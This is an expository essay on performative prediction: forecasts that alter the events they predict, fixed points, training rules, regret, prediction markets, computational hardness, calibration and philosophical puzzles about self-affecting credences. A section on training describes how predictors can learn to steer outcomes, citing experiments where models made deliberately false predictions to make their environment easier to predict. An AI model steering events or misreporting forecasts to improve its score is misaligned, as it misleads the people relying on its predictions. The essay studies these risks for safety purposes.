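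Under the Brier rule, a step of size a moves the forecast a fraction 2a of the way from p to f(p), so a step size of one half is the same as retraining. Smaller steps take longer but can converge when retraining doesn't. In the underdog race, a step size of 0.1 takes the forecast from 52% to 51.2%, then to 50.88%, and eventually toward the fixed point at 50⅔%. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps converge to a fixed point from nearby forecasts if the slope of f at the fixed point is below 1, even if it is steeply negative. Retraining also requires a slope above −1.

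In the bank example, gradient steps move the forecast away from the tipping point at 60%, as repeated revision does, and it ends at 10% or 90%. A newspaper that maximized its Brier score would publish 100% whatever its starting forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues consider the stop-gradient safer because its choice of fixed point depends on accidents such as the starting forecast, not on a goal such as making the world more predictable. This protects depositors only partly, since a forecast that happens to start at 61% still ends with a 90% chance of a run.

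### Learning from one outcome at a time

So far each step has used the exact chance f(p), but a forecaster sees only whether the event happened. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an online version of the procedure, in which the forecaster publishes a forecast, observes one outcome, and adjusts the forecast to improve its score on that outcome. For the Brier rule, the update is

new forecast = p + 2a(y − p),

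where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With a = 0.05, a forecast of 50% rises to 55% if the candidate wins and falls to 45% if the candidate loses. The candidate wins with a chance of 57.5%, so the average new forecast is 50.75%. The stop-gradient step gives exactly the same number. By the time the update happens, the outcome is a fixed fact, so the calculation contains no slope for the forecast's influence and the programmer need not remove one.

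With a constant step size, chance results keep moving the forecast. At a = 0.05, it would fluctuate around 60% with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. For the forecast to settle, the steps have to shrink over time. If the t-th step moves the forecast 1/t of the way to the latest outcome, the forecast equals the share of past elections that the candidates won. After 1,000 elections, this share is typically within about two points of 60%.

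Publishing the past frequency is a simple case of what Stuart Armstrong calls a "backwards-facing oracle", a system that fits each new prediction to all past outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson analyze a version that learns by gradient steps. They prove that if f is continuous and the predictions settle on a value strictly between 0% and 100%, that value is a fixed point.

Early luck can decide which fixed point a procedure settles on. Suppose the newspaper starts with no record and publishes the share of similar banks that have suffered runs. If the first bank suffers a run, the next forecast is 100%, which makes another run 94.6% likely. If the first bank avoids a run, the next forecast is 0% and the chance of a run is 8.1%. Two newspapers that follow the same procedure can build up very different records, and each record will seem to confirm the forecasts of the newspaper that built it.

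### Which comparison defines regret?

Many learning methods come with a guarantee about regret, the amount by which a learner's total score falls short of some comparison. Whether such a guarantee leads to accurate forecasts depends on the comparison. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the learner with an expert who sees each forecast P before the outcome, and so knows the chance f(P), but does not know whether the event will happen. They score the expert on the outcomes that the learner's forecasts produced. The best such expert always reports f(P), so after T rounds the regret is

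Regret(T) = Σ [S(f(Pₜ), Yₜ) − S(Pₜ, Yₜ)],

where Pₜ is the forecast in round t and Yₜ is the outcome.

Under the Brier rule, the expected regret in each round is the squared reporting error. A forecaster who always publishes 65% in the election adds about 0.0014 of expected regret every round. One who starts at 50% and retrains on the exact chances has a total expected regret of 0.006, however long the series continues.

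Theorem 10 states that, with probability 1, regret is sublinear (its average per round tends to zero) if and only if the average reporting error tends to zero. The theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, scores with bounded variance, and a response function and expected scores that are continuous over the range of forecasts used. The forecasts need not converge. A newspaper could switch between 10% and 90% forever and have no regret, because both are correct when it publishes them. If the forecasts do converge, the limit is a fixed point exactly when regret is sublinear.

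Two other comparisons would give different results. Meena Jagadeesan and others scored each alternative forecast on the outcome it would have caused. By that standard, the correct forecast of 60% has a regret of 0.00125 per election, because a forecast of 65% would have had a lower penalty. Under the same standard, no-regret learners converge to the score-maximizing report.

The most common definition of regret compares the learner with the best single forecast for the outcomes that occurred. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that low regret of this kind always gives a stable mixture of models, no matter how people respond. A stable mixture can still consist of inaccurate forecasts. In the epidemic example, a forecaster could alternate between 50%, which makes a wave certain, and a number slightly above 50%, which prevents it.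 Each forecast has a penalty of about 0.25, and no single forecast would have done noticeably better on the same outcomes. Yet every forecast misses the resulting chance by about 50 percentage points. The expert in Theorem 10 would have reported 100% and 0% in turn, with no penalty.

Theorem 10 therefore gives the right standard for someone who wants accurate forecasts. But it is an equivalence and does not provide an algorithm that meets the standard or show that one always exists.

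### Markets with small and large traders

In a market, several people's forecasts combine into one public number. Oesterheld and colleagues model this as a game in which each trader i simultaneously submits a probability pᵢ. Trader i has a weight wᵢ, representing their share of the market's capital, and the weights add up to 1. The market's prediction p̂ is the weighted average of the submissions. The event then happens with probability f(p̂), and each trader is scored on their own submission.

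If a trader raises their forecast by one point, the market's prediction rises by only wᵢ points. Theorem 11 therefore limits the trader's error in equilibrium to wᵢ times what it would be for a lone forecaster:

|pᵢ − f(p̂)| ≤ wᵢ · |f′(p̂)G′(pᵢ)| / G″(pᵢ).

Treutlein and Hudson show that this holds with equality unless the trader reports 0% or 100%. With equal traders and the Brier rule, the election gives these results:

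| Number of traders | Market prediction | Resulting chance | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 61.25% | 3.75 |
| 2 | 62% | 60.5% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 60.34% | 60.09% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 60.03% | 60.01% | 0.03 |

Each trader still has a stake in the outcome and would prefer it to be more predictable. But a small trader has little effect on the outcome and bears the full loss from a false report, so misreporting is rarely profitable.

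One large trader can keep a market's prediction away from a fixed point. Suppose one trader has 90% of the capital and ten others have 1% each. In equilibrium, the large trader reports 64.1% and the small ones report 61.0%. The market predicts 63.8%, almost three points above the candidate's actual chance of 61.0%. Each small trader's report is within a few hundredths of a point of the actual chance.

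Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if everyone ignored the market's number and looked to the small traders for a better forecast, the small traders' reports would influence the election instead, and the model would no longer describe the situation.

The theorem also assumes that all traders know the response function and care only about their scores. A trader who has bet against a bank's shares could gain far more by causing a run than by forecasting it well. Oesterheld and colleagues do not show that an equilibrium always exists, and they leave open what happens when people trade repeatedly or have private information. Most real prediction markets involve both, so the result is better evidence about the effect of market size than about the accuracy of any particular market.

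When there are several fixed points, having many small traders doesn't determine which one the market reaches. If they all expect the market to predict a 90% chance of a bank run, a run becomes 90% likely and each trader does best by reporting about 90%. The same holds for 10%, and even for 60%.

### How training can restore the incentive to influence

All these procedures hold the outcome constant when they evaluate a possible change to the forecast. Other common methods compare the scores that different forecasts actually received, and those scores include the effects of steering. Oesterheld and colleagues give three examples.

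- **Policy gradients.** This method tries out slightly different forecasts and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In the election, a forecast of 59% has an expected penalty of 0.2406 and a forecast of 61% has one of 0.2396, so the method moves upward past the correct 60%. It settles at 65%.
- **Learned values.** A system can try many forecasts, estimate the average score of each, and then publish the one with the best estimate. With enough data, this is the score-maximizing report.
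- **Selection of training methods.** A developer may test several learning algorithms and keep the one with the highest total score. This favors algorithms that steer, even if each algorithm uses a stop-gradient internally.

Selecting the model with the best score can make a bad outcome more likely even when every candidate's forecasts are correct. Suppose a developer tries two newspaper models on separate sets of banks, one that always publishes 60% and one that always publishes 90%, and keeps the one with the lower Brier penalty. Both are correct, but the 90% model has the lower penalty, and keeping it makes the chance of a run 30 points higher than keeping the other would. A test on historical records would not have this effect, because neither model could have influenced them.

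A system learns to steer outcomes faster when it gains more by doing so. In the election, the penalties for 60% and 65% differ by 0.00125, so a developer would need about 80,000 elections with each forecast before the expected difference was twice its standard error. For the bank, a developer would need about 340 cases with each forecast to show that 100% scores better than 10%. Comparing scores is therefore a serious danger for a system that makes many predictions with strong effects, such as a recommendation service, but a minor one where influence is weak and data are scarce.

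A system may also learn to steer outcomes without any of these methods. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that a model may search possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score, either by design or as a habit learned in training. A model trained only on historical data may do the same once its predictions start to affect events. The slope used in training can't rule this out, because the same data may fit both a model that optimizes for accuracy and one that optimizes for its score, and the two differ only when their predictions influence events. More generally, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions could benefit from making the world more predictable.

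### Tests on trained models

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learning algorithms exploit their influence over what they predict. In one test, a model predicted two random numbers, both zero on average, so the most accurate prediction for each was zero. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. Models trained by plain gradient descent did not exploit this.

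Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make the false prediction. Models that happened to make it had easier rounds afterwards, so the method copied them more often, even though no model had calculated the benefit.

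Another test showed that a system can behave this way even if it aims only at immediate reward. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent played against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raised the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that ignored the future should have defected every time. Yet in three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, with a reward of −0.5. Its estimate for cooperating therefore included a benefit that came from the previous move.

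Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment after every round. A model that makes its environment easier to predict then benefits whichever model comes next. Swapping brought the unwanted behavior close to the level of plain training in both tests, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent.

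It did not work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed users' interests and how often they came back. There, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users faster and changed their interests more overall. The increase in influence appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a weak model may pass such a test simply because it is weak.

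These experiments show that the training method can determine whether a system exploits its influence, even when the scoring rule stays the same. They do not show how often systems do this in practice, because the environments were built to offer the opportunity and the recommender was a single-layer network. Comparable tests on current language models are hard to find.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead propose a stricter rule for training. They require it to be "consequence-invariant", so that the effects of a deployed prediction never influence how the system learns or which version its developers keep. This excludes policy gradients on real outcomes and selection by real-world scores. It also excludes repeated retraining and online learning, since both use data that the system's own predictions have changed.

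A predictor trained this way could still report a fixed point, but it would have to infer people's reactions from a fixed set of data, without seeing how they responded to its own earlier forecasts. Bengio and colleagues prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under certain assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are rare among those the training could produce. They have not yet specified a complete algorithm, so no experiment has shown how much accuracy a system would lose by never learning from the effects of its own forecasts.

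## Can a fixed point be found when predictions have strong or abrupt effects?

Retraining and small gradient steps can fail when a forecast strongly affects the outcome. A forecaster can instead search for a fixed point by publishing trial forecasts and measuring the outcomes. For a single yes-or-no event with a continuous response function, this takes only a few trials. When a forecast consists of many numbers, the search can take more trials than anyone could carry out. If the response function has a jump, there may be no fixed point.

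### Bisection

A forecast p is too low if f(p) is above p, and too high if f(p) is below p. If f is continuous, a fixed point lies between any forecast that is too low and any that is too high. Bisection starts with one forecast of each kind, publishes the forecast halfway between them, and keeps the half of the interval that still has one end too low and the other too high.

In the underdog election, where retraining swings ever more widely, a forecast of 50% is too low because the candidate gets 52%, and a forecast of 52% is too high because the candidate gets 48%. The pollster then tries the midpoint, 51%, which is too high because it leads to 50%. The next midpoint, 50.5%, is too low because it leads to 51%, and the one after that, 50.75%, is too high because it leads to 50.5%. After these three trials, the pollster knows that the correct forecast is between 50.5% and 50.75%. Each trial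 halves the interval however steep f is, so a pollster who starts with the full range of 0% to 100% can narrow it to about a tenth of a percentage point in ten trials.

Bisection can even find a tipping point. For the bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a forecast of 50% is too high and one of 80% is too low, so a search between them ends at 60%. A search between 0% and 100% ends at 10%.

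In practice, the forecaster has to estimate f(p) from outcomes. In the first election example, a forecast of 62.5% leads to a 60.6% chance. The forecaster would need about 2,700 elections to show that the forecast is too high, with a gap of twice the standard error.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study prediction sets, which are lists of outcomes meant to include the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. They prove that when the influence bound L is 1 or more, no finite number of observations can guarantee a set that is valid at the fixed point and also rules out at least one outcome. Their proof compares two response functions that are nearly the same but have very different fixed points. For example, the chance might be 0.1 percentage points above the forecast in one, up to a maximum of 99.9%, and 0.1 points below it in the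 other, down to a minimum of 0.1%. The fixed points are then 99.9% and 0.1%. A forecast of 50% leads to a chance of 50.1% in one case and 49.9% in the other, and it takes about a million observations to tell these apart. For any larger number of observations, one can choose a difference too small for them to detect.

This matters less to someone who only wants a small reporting error, because in both of these worlds every forecast is within a tenth of a point of the resulting chance.

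### Forecasts made of many numbers

A navigation service may predict traffic on a hundred roads at once. A trial shows which predictions were too high and which too low, but raising the prediction for one road changes the traffic on others. The service therefore can't discard half of the possible forecasts after each trial, as bisection does.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, asked whether some cleverer method could still find a stable prediction quickly. They measure the strength of a prediction's influence by

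ρ = Lβ/α,

where L is the influence bound, β limits how fast the penalty's slope can change, and α is the penalty's least curvature. Retraining is sure to converge when this ratio is below 1, because one round multiplies the distance between two predictions by at most ρ. In the examples that prove their main result, the penalty is a squared distance and ρ is simply L.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when ρ can exceed 1, finding even an approximately stable prediction is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. Similarly, someone at one end of a corridor with no branches knows that it has another end, but the corridor may be too long to walk. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class, including finding Nash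 equilibria in arbitrary games. Computer scientists consider such a method unlikely, though no one has proved it impossible.

The proof turns an arbitrary fixed-point problem into a forecasting problem. Let T be any continuous rule that turns a list of numbers x into another list from the same region. Now imagine a public that reacts to the forecast x by producing the outcomes

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x),

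where λ is a small positive number. The forecast is correct when x = g(x), which simplifies to x = T(x). Anyone who could quickly find a correct forecast for every such public could therefore quickly find a fixed point of any T.

For example, let T be the earlier rule for three candidates, which turns 50%, 30% and 20% into 30%, 20% and 50%. With λ = 0.1, the same forecast leads to chances of 48%, 29% and 23%. The only correct forecast is still one third for each candidate.

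Mixing in so much of the forecast itself keeps ρ close to 1, but it also shrinks the reporting error to λ times the distance between x and T(x). With λ = 0.1, a forecast has to be ten times as accurate before it reveals an equally good fixed point of T. The difficulty of the problem therefore depends on how ρ − 1 compares with the permitted error ε:

| Strength of influence | What researchers have proved |
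|---|---|
| ρ below 1 | Retraining converges, but the number of rounds grows like 1/(1 − ρ) |
| ρ up to 1 plus a multiple of ε⁴ | A method exists whose running time grows moderately with the number of dimensions and the number of correct digits |
| ρ up to 1 plus a small multiple of ε | A method exists whose running time grows like a power of 1/ε |
| ρ up to about 1 + 68ε | The problem is PPAD-hard |

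The third row comes from a 2025 result by Jelena Diakonikolas. For an error of 0.001, the problem is already hard when ρ may reach 1.07, so the change from easy to hard is sharp. It remains hard even for a linear response if predictions must stay within fixed limits and the response can go outside them. If a linear response always stays within the limits, solving ordinary linear equations gives the fixed point.

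Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of trials without any assumption about PPAD. Suppose each trial gives the exact result of retraining after a chosen prediction. In the worst case, the number of trials needed still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions d, even if the permitted error is constant and ρ is only slightly above 1.

### What this means for a few outcomes

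A forecast over k outcomes has d = k − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event, d = 1, and bisection works however large ρ is. The lower bound on trials builds on a 1989 theorem that for d ≥ 3, the number of trials grows at least like (1/ε) to the power d − 2, where ε is the permitted error. Halving ε therefore roughly doubles the minimum number of trials in the worst case when there are four outcomes, and multiplies it by about a thousand when there are thirteen.

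Anagnostides and colleagues' hardness proof for forecasts with two free numbers, as in a three-candidate election, applies only when the permitted error is exponentially small. A forecaster who uses whole percentages has only 5,151 possible forecasts for three candidates. If the forecaster knows the response function, a computer can check them all, and at least one will be nearly correct unless the response is very steep. Checking every forecast is infeasible for ten yes-or-no events that all influence one another, because there are more than 10²⁰ combinations of whole percentages.

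The hardness results are therefore a serious obstacle for a model with thousands of adjustable parameters, but not for an ordinary election forecast. They are also worst-case results. Mathematicians can construct a hypothetical public whose reactions make the fixed point hard to find, but that doesn't show that real drivers or voters react in such a complicated way.

### Choosing a forecast at random

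Suppose an event happens exactly when the published forecast is below 50%. As in the epidemic example, no forecast is correct. Bisection closes in on 50% without finding a fixed point, but it does find pairs of nearby forecasts where one is too low and the other too high, such as 49% and 51%. If the forecaster tosses a coin to decide which of the two to publish, the event happens half the time, which matches the average forecast of 50%.

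This mixture is close to what Farina and Perdomo call stable, because no single prediction would have a much lower expected penalty on the outcomes the mixture produces. A stable mixture is a mixed equilibrium, as when a player in a game chooses a move at random. A forecaster can find a nearly stable mixture by running any algorithm with low regret against the best constant prediction, then choosing at random among the predictions published during the run.

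The proof works because these algorithms keep their guarantee even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A public that reacts to forecasts can't cause more regret than the worst such opponent, so the guarantee holds however the public reacts. If one of the T published predictions is drawn at random and published again, it produces the same distribution of outcomes as before. Chance differences between the observed and expected penalties cancel on average, so no constant prediction can beat this random mixture by more than the total regret divided by T.

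For the Brier penalty, one suitable algorithm publishes the share of past events that happened. On the test event, if the first forecast is 0%, the next ones are 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%. The forecasts approach 50%, while the event continues to alternate between happening and not happening. By the regret bound, after 1,000 rounds no constant forecast can have an expected penalty more than 0.008 below the mixture's. If the forecaster retrained on only the latest result, the forecast would alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

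Publishing a thousand predictions may be impractical. A large social media platform can collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but may be able to replace its model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number of published predictions to roughly d log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted gap to the best constant prediction. Their method resembles bisection in many dimensions. After each trial, it uses the slope of the penalty to cut away part of the region, and at the end it calculates how often to use each prediction it tried. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when ε is small.

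This does not contradict the PPAD result, because a stable mixture only has to meet a weaker condition than a single stable prediction. When influence is weak (ρ is at most 1), the average of the predictions in a mixture found by this method is itself approximately stable. On the test event, where the jump makes ρ infinite, the average of 49% and 51% is 50%, but the event never happens after a 50% forecast, so the average is not stable.

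### Which tests does the mixture pass?

Stability only compares the mixture with constant predictions. Perdomo considers a wider range of tests. Each one assigns a weight c(x, p) to a case with known features x and published forecast p. A forecaster passes with tolerance ε if the average of

c(x, p)(y − p)

is within ε of zero. If every case has weight 1, the test compares the average forecast with the share of events that happen. If only patients over 60 have weight 1 and all others have weight 0, it makes that comparison for the older patients alone. Perdomo calls a forecaster who passes every test in a chosen collection "performatively multicalibrated".

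To find such a forecaster, Perdomo reduces the problem to online calibration, in which an algorithm has to keep its accumulated weighted errors small against an opponent who sees each forecast first:

1. Run the algorithm for n rounds, publishing its forecasts and recording the outcomes.
2. Keep the n forecasting rules it used, one from each round.
3. For each new case, choose one of these rules at random and publish its forecast.

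With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test in a collection C is then at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√[(log|C| + log(1/δ))/n],

where Regret(n) is the algorithm's limit on the accumulated weighted error, and |C| is the number of tests. The second term allows for bad luck in the sample. Perdomo assumes that forecasts can change outcomes but not the features x, and allows the response to be as abrupt as one likes.

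If the weights change continuously with the forecast, the existing K29 algorithm keeps the first term to at most √(|C|/n). For 100 tests and 99% confidence, the whole bound is 0.22 after 10,000 rounds and 0.022 after a million. The guarantee is general, but tightening it takes a lot of data.

K29 also uses bisection, but it searches the forecaster's past errors, so it doesn't need to know f. For each possible forecast p, it adds up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to those from similar cases with forecasts close to p. It then looks for a p that makes this sum zero. If there is none, it publishes 0% or 100%, whichever ensures that the next error can't add to the old ones. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) calls this approach "forecast hedging" and remarks that it is really "backcasting", because it protects the past record without predicting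 what will happen next.

The test event shows how much depends on the choice of tests. Here are the results for the 49% and 51% mixture, and for a mixture whose two forecasts are closer together:

| Measure | 49% or 51% | 49.9% or 50.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average error over all forecasts | 0 | 0 |
| Average error with gradually changing weights | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Average error with weight only on the lower forecast | 0.255 | 0.2505 |
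| Brier penalty above that of the best constant forecast | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |
| Reporting error of each published number | 0.51 | 0.501 |

In the second row, the lower forecast has full weight, and the weight falls steadily to zero for forecasts ten points away. This gives the upper forecast a weight of 0.8 in the first mixture and 0.98 in the second. As the two forecasts move closer together, the test gives them more similar weights, and their errors cancel more fully. A test that separates them completely always detects the error. To pass every bounded test, including abrupt ones like this, each published number would have to be a fixed point, equal to the chance that results from publishing it.

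The excess Brier penalty also shrinks as the forecasts get closer together, but it never reaches zero. Farina and Perdomo use a similar jump to prove that sometimes no mixture is exactly stable, even though mixtures can come arbitrarily close to stability.

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, use almost the same event to distinguish two kinds of calibration. Ordinary calibration treats 49.99% and 50.01% as separate forecasts, and no method can achieve it here if the event depends on the number people actually see. Smooth calibration groups nearby forecasts together, so a forecaster can achieve it on this event without randomizing, by publishing 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. They prove that some non-random method achieves smooth calibration whatever the public does.

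Smooth calibration is much more demanding when the response is continuous. Nearby forecasts then lead to nearby chances, so their errors are similar and can't cancel. Most of a smoothly calibrated forecaster's predictions must therefore be close to fixed points. Foster and Hart note that a method that guarantees smooth calibration can find approximate fixed points of any continuous function, which connects it to the PPAD problems.

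### Is the random forecast honest?

Before the coin toss, the event's true chance is 50%. A reader who would make the same decision after a forecast of 49% or 51% can rely on either number in the long run. Suppose a ticket costs €40 and pays €100 if the event happens. The reader buys it after either forecast, and it pays €50 on average, close to the €49 or €51 that the forecasts imply. Foster and Hart use this reasoning to defend weaker forms of calibration. People whose decisions change only gradually with the forecast need to know only its approximate value.

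But the test event exists only because someone reacts very differently to 49% and 51%. Another reader who knows this can win every time by buying tickets only after a forecast of 49%. This reader can infer exactly what will happen from the published number, while a reader who takes it at face value learns only that the odds are about even.

By Oesterheld and colleagues' standard, neither number is honest, because a forecaster who has just published 49% knows that the event will happen. The mixture is calibrated only on average. The forecaster could truthfully announce the coin toss and say that the event will happen half the time, but that wouldn't make either published forecast correct.

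How misleading the numbers are depends on the size of the jump. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin, where students predicted to fall below a cutoff get extra help, that the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Suppose, using invented figures, that help raises a student's chance from 75% to 85%, and that a school helps everyone whose forecast is below 80%. No single forecast is correct, but tossing a coin to choose between 79.9% and 80.1% is right on average, and each number misses by only about five points. Many readers could accept that error. But the coin toss would decide which of two identical students gets help. If the forecaster published 79.9% for both, each forecast would still miss by about five points, and both students would get help.

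## What should one believe when the belief itself changes the facts?

In the elections and bank runs, only the published forecast influenced the event. But a belief can change the facts without anyone announcing it. A patient's optimism may improve the odds of recovery, and a student who expects to do badly in an exam may study harder and do well. These people still need to work out how confident they should be, but a better scoring rule can't help them because nobody pays them for accuracy.

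Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and measure it from 0 to 1, like a probability. In 2013 Hilary Greaves published several puzzle cases in which a person's credence affects whether the thing believed is true. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, discuss three of them, including these two:

- **Leap.** Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is x.
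- **Promotion.** Alice's insecure boss prefers employees who lack confidence, and Alice is hopeless at hiding what she thinks. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.

The response function f now takes a credence as its input instead of a published forecast. In Leap, f(x) = x, so every credence is a fixed point. In Promotion, f(x) = 1 − x, so the only fixed point is 1/2.

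### Counting the effects of a belief

One approach, epistemic decision theory, is to treat credences as options and choose the one with the best expected accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that the theory adapts the ordinary theory of choice, replacing actions with states of belief and practical benefits with purely epistemic ones such as accuracy.

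With the Brier penalty as the measure of inaccuracy, Bob's expected penalty for credence x is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

This is 0.21 if he is 70% confident and zero if he is certain of success or certain of failure. If Bob cares only about accuracy, he should adopt one of the two extremes, and it makes no difference which. Alice's expected penalty is

(1 − x)(1 − x)² + x·x² = 1 − 3x + 3x²,

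which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 0.25.

A forecaster who published x would face the same expected penalties, so the credence this rule recommends is also the score-maximizing report. In Promotion it is also the fixed point, but only because the fixed point happens to be 50%, where the Brier penalty is the same whether or not Alice is promoted. Suppose Alice had a milder boss, with f(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x. The fixed point would be 60%, with an expected penalty of 0.24. The rule would recommend 57.5%, which gives her a 61.25% chance of promotion and a slightly lower expected penalty of 0.239.

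Decision theorists disagree about how an option's consequences should count. Konek and Levinstein use a general formula from the philosopher James Joyce, which evaluates each act on the supposition that one performs it. Evidential decision theory treats this supposition as news and evaluates the act by what it would indicate about the world, while causal decision theory evaluates it by what it would bring about. In Leap and Promotion, a credence indicates a certain chance because it causes that chance, so the two theories recommend the same credences.

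The evidential and causal rules differ when a credence is correlated with the outcome but doesn't affect it. Suppose students with credence x of passing an exam pass with frequency 0.45 + 0.25x, but only because good preparation makes students both confident and successful. Suppose also that a student can't judge their own preparation except through their credence. The evidential rule recommends a credence of 65%, as it would for a forecaster in the first election example, because students with that credence have more predictable results than those at 60%. The causal rule doesn't recommend this, because becoming more confident won't improve the student's preparation, so the student gains nothing by moving away from their best estimate of the chance.

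### Credences one would keep

However, the student's best estimate depends on their credence, because the credence is evidence about their preparation. A student who is 65% confident can infer a chance of 61.25% and should lower their credence. Only a student who is 60% confident has no reason to change it.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced a test of this kind for ordinary choices, to deal with cases such as Newcomb's problem, where an act is evidence about something it can't influence. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, informally describes a ratifiable act as one that is optimal if chosen. A "deliberational" version of causal decision theory applies the same test to credences. A credence passes if it still looks best once one has it and has considered what having it indicates.

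For the exam, this gives the fixed point. Leap and Promotion need a further step, because changing one's credence in those cases would also change the facts. If Bob is 70% confident and counts the effects of changing his mind, he will see that certainty would have no expected penalty, so 70% will fail the test. To get the fixed points, he has to hold the chance at the value set by his present credence. The credence that then looks best is f(x), so a person keeps credence x only if f(x) = x. The forecaster in the two-player game made the same comparison by treating the other player's probability as given.

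Bob no longer rates certainty of success above his present credence of 70%, because the chance stays at 70%. The same reasoning would support him if his credence were 20% or 95%, so every credence in Leap passes.

Alice passes the test only at a credence of 1/2, but she won't get there by following it. If she is 30% confident, her chance is 70%, so she judges a credence of 70% to be best. If she adopts it, her chance falls to 30%, and 30% looks best again. Konek and Levinstein conclude that one can't simply say Alice should adopt 1/2 for the sake of accuracy, since with any other credence she would prefer one that is neither her own nor 1/2. She could reach 1/2 by moving only halfway towards the credence that looks best, but that rule isn't part of the test.

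### Buying accuracy with an obvious falsehood

Greaves's hardest case is Imps. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that the first child is there is x, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5x. Emily also has a credence that each of the ten will come out, which in the table equals that child's chance of doing so.

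| Credence in the visible child | Chance for each other child | Penalty for the visible child | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Emily denies what she can see, she is completely wrong about one child and exactly right about ten. Greaves called this an "epistemic bribe". Under the Brier penalty, taking the bribe lowers Emily's expected total penalty whenever there are at least five children in the summerhouse. With exactly four, the expected total is the same whatever her credence in the visible child. Under the logarithmic score, a credence of zero in a truth has an infinite penalty, so Emily would not go all the way to zero. But Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, one can build a case in which taking a bribe improves the expected total.

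Greaves thought that any theory that bases rational belief on accuracy would have to approve of the bribe, because such a theory adds up accuracy over all of a person's credences. Holding the facts fixed avoids this result. The child in front of Emily is there however her credences have affected the summerhouse, so a credence of 100% fits that fact best. The only set of credences she would keep is 100% for the visible child and 50% for each of the others. This is the fixed point, though its expected penalty is two and a half times that of the bribe.

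### Why hold the facts fixed?

So far we have only seen that one rule gives the more intuitive answer, but Konek and Levinstein also offer a reason for using it, based on an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not fix it. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Actions are good if they make the world match what we want, while beliefs are good if they match the world.

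Konek and Levinstein therefore separate Emily's state of belief from the act of getting herself into it. Adopting credence 0 is the best act for someone who wants only accuracy, but the resulting state is bad, because anyone in it who took account of the evidence would prefer a different one. On their view, a person is epistemically irrational if they prefer some other set of credences to their own, or ought to prefer one given their evidence.

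They argue that the first evaluation is practical even when accuracy is the only goal. Building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary might also make your beliefs more accurate, but you don't believe irrationally if you do neither. They also imagine that Emily can reach credence 0 by two mental routes, only one of which draws the other children outside. The benefit then comes from the route, since the credence is the same either way.

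An obvious objection is that this view can require people to have credences they know will be less accurate than others they could have had. Konek and Levinstein reply with an analogy to choosing a birthday present. You could guarantee that your partner wants her present by buying socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want them. Finding out what she already wants is less certain to succeed, but it is the better way to choose a present.

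The reply is persuasive about what makes a belief reasonable, but it gives up part of the idea that accuracy is the basic good in matters of belief. If it is, one might expect more accuracy to be better however one obtains it. Konek and Levinstein accept that their norms are not always sensible policies for maximizing accuracy. They value accuracy that comes from fitting beliefs to the world, so Emily can't justify the bribe by the total accuracy it would produce.

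Some philosophers still prefer to judge a belief by its effects. The *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a rule of this kind against the objection about bribes, and contrasts the rule with "actualist" norms, such as believing what is in fact likely given your evidence. The dispute is partly about what "should believe" means. A person might have good reason to take a pill that produces one false belief and many true ones, even though the false belief would still be contrary to the evidence.

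### When every credence fits the evidence

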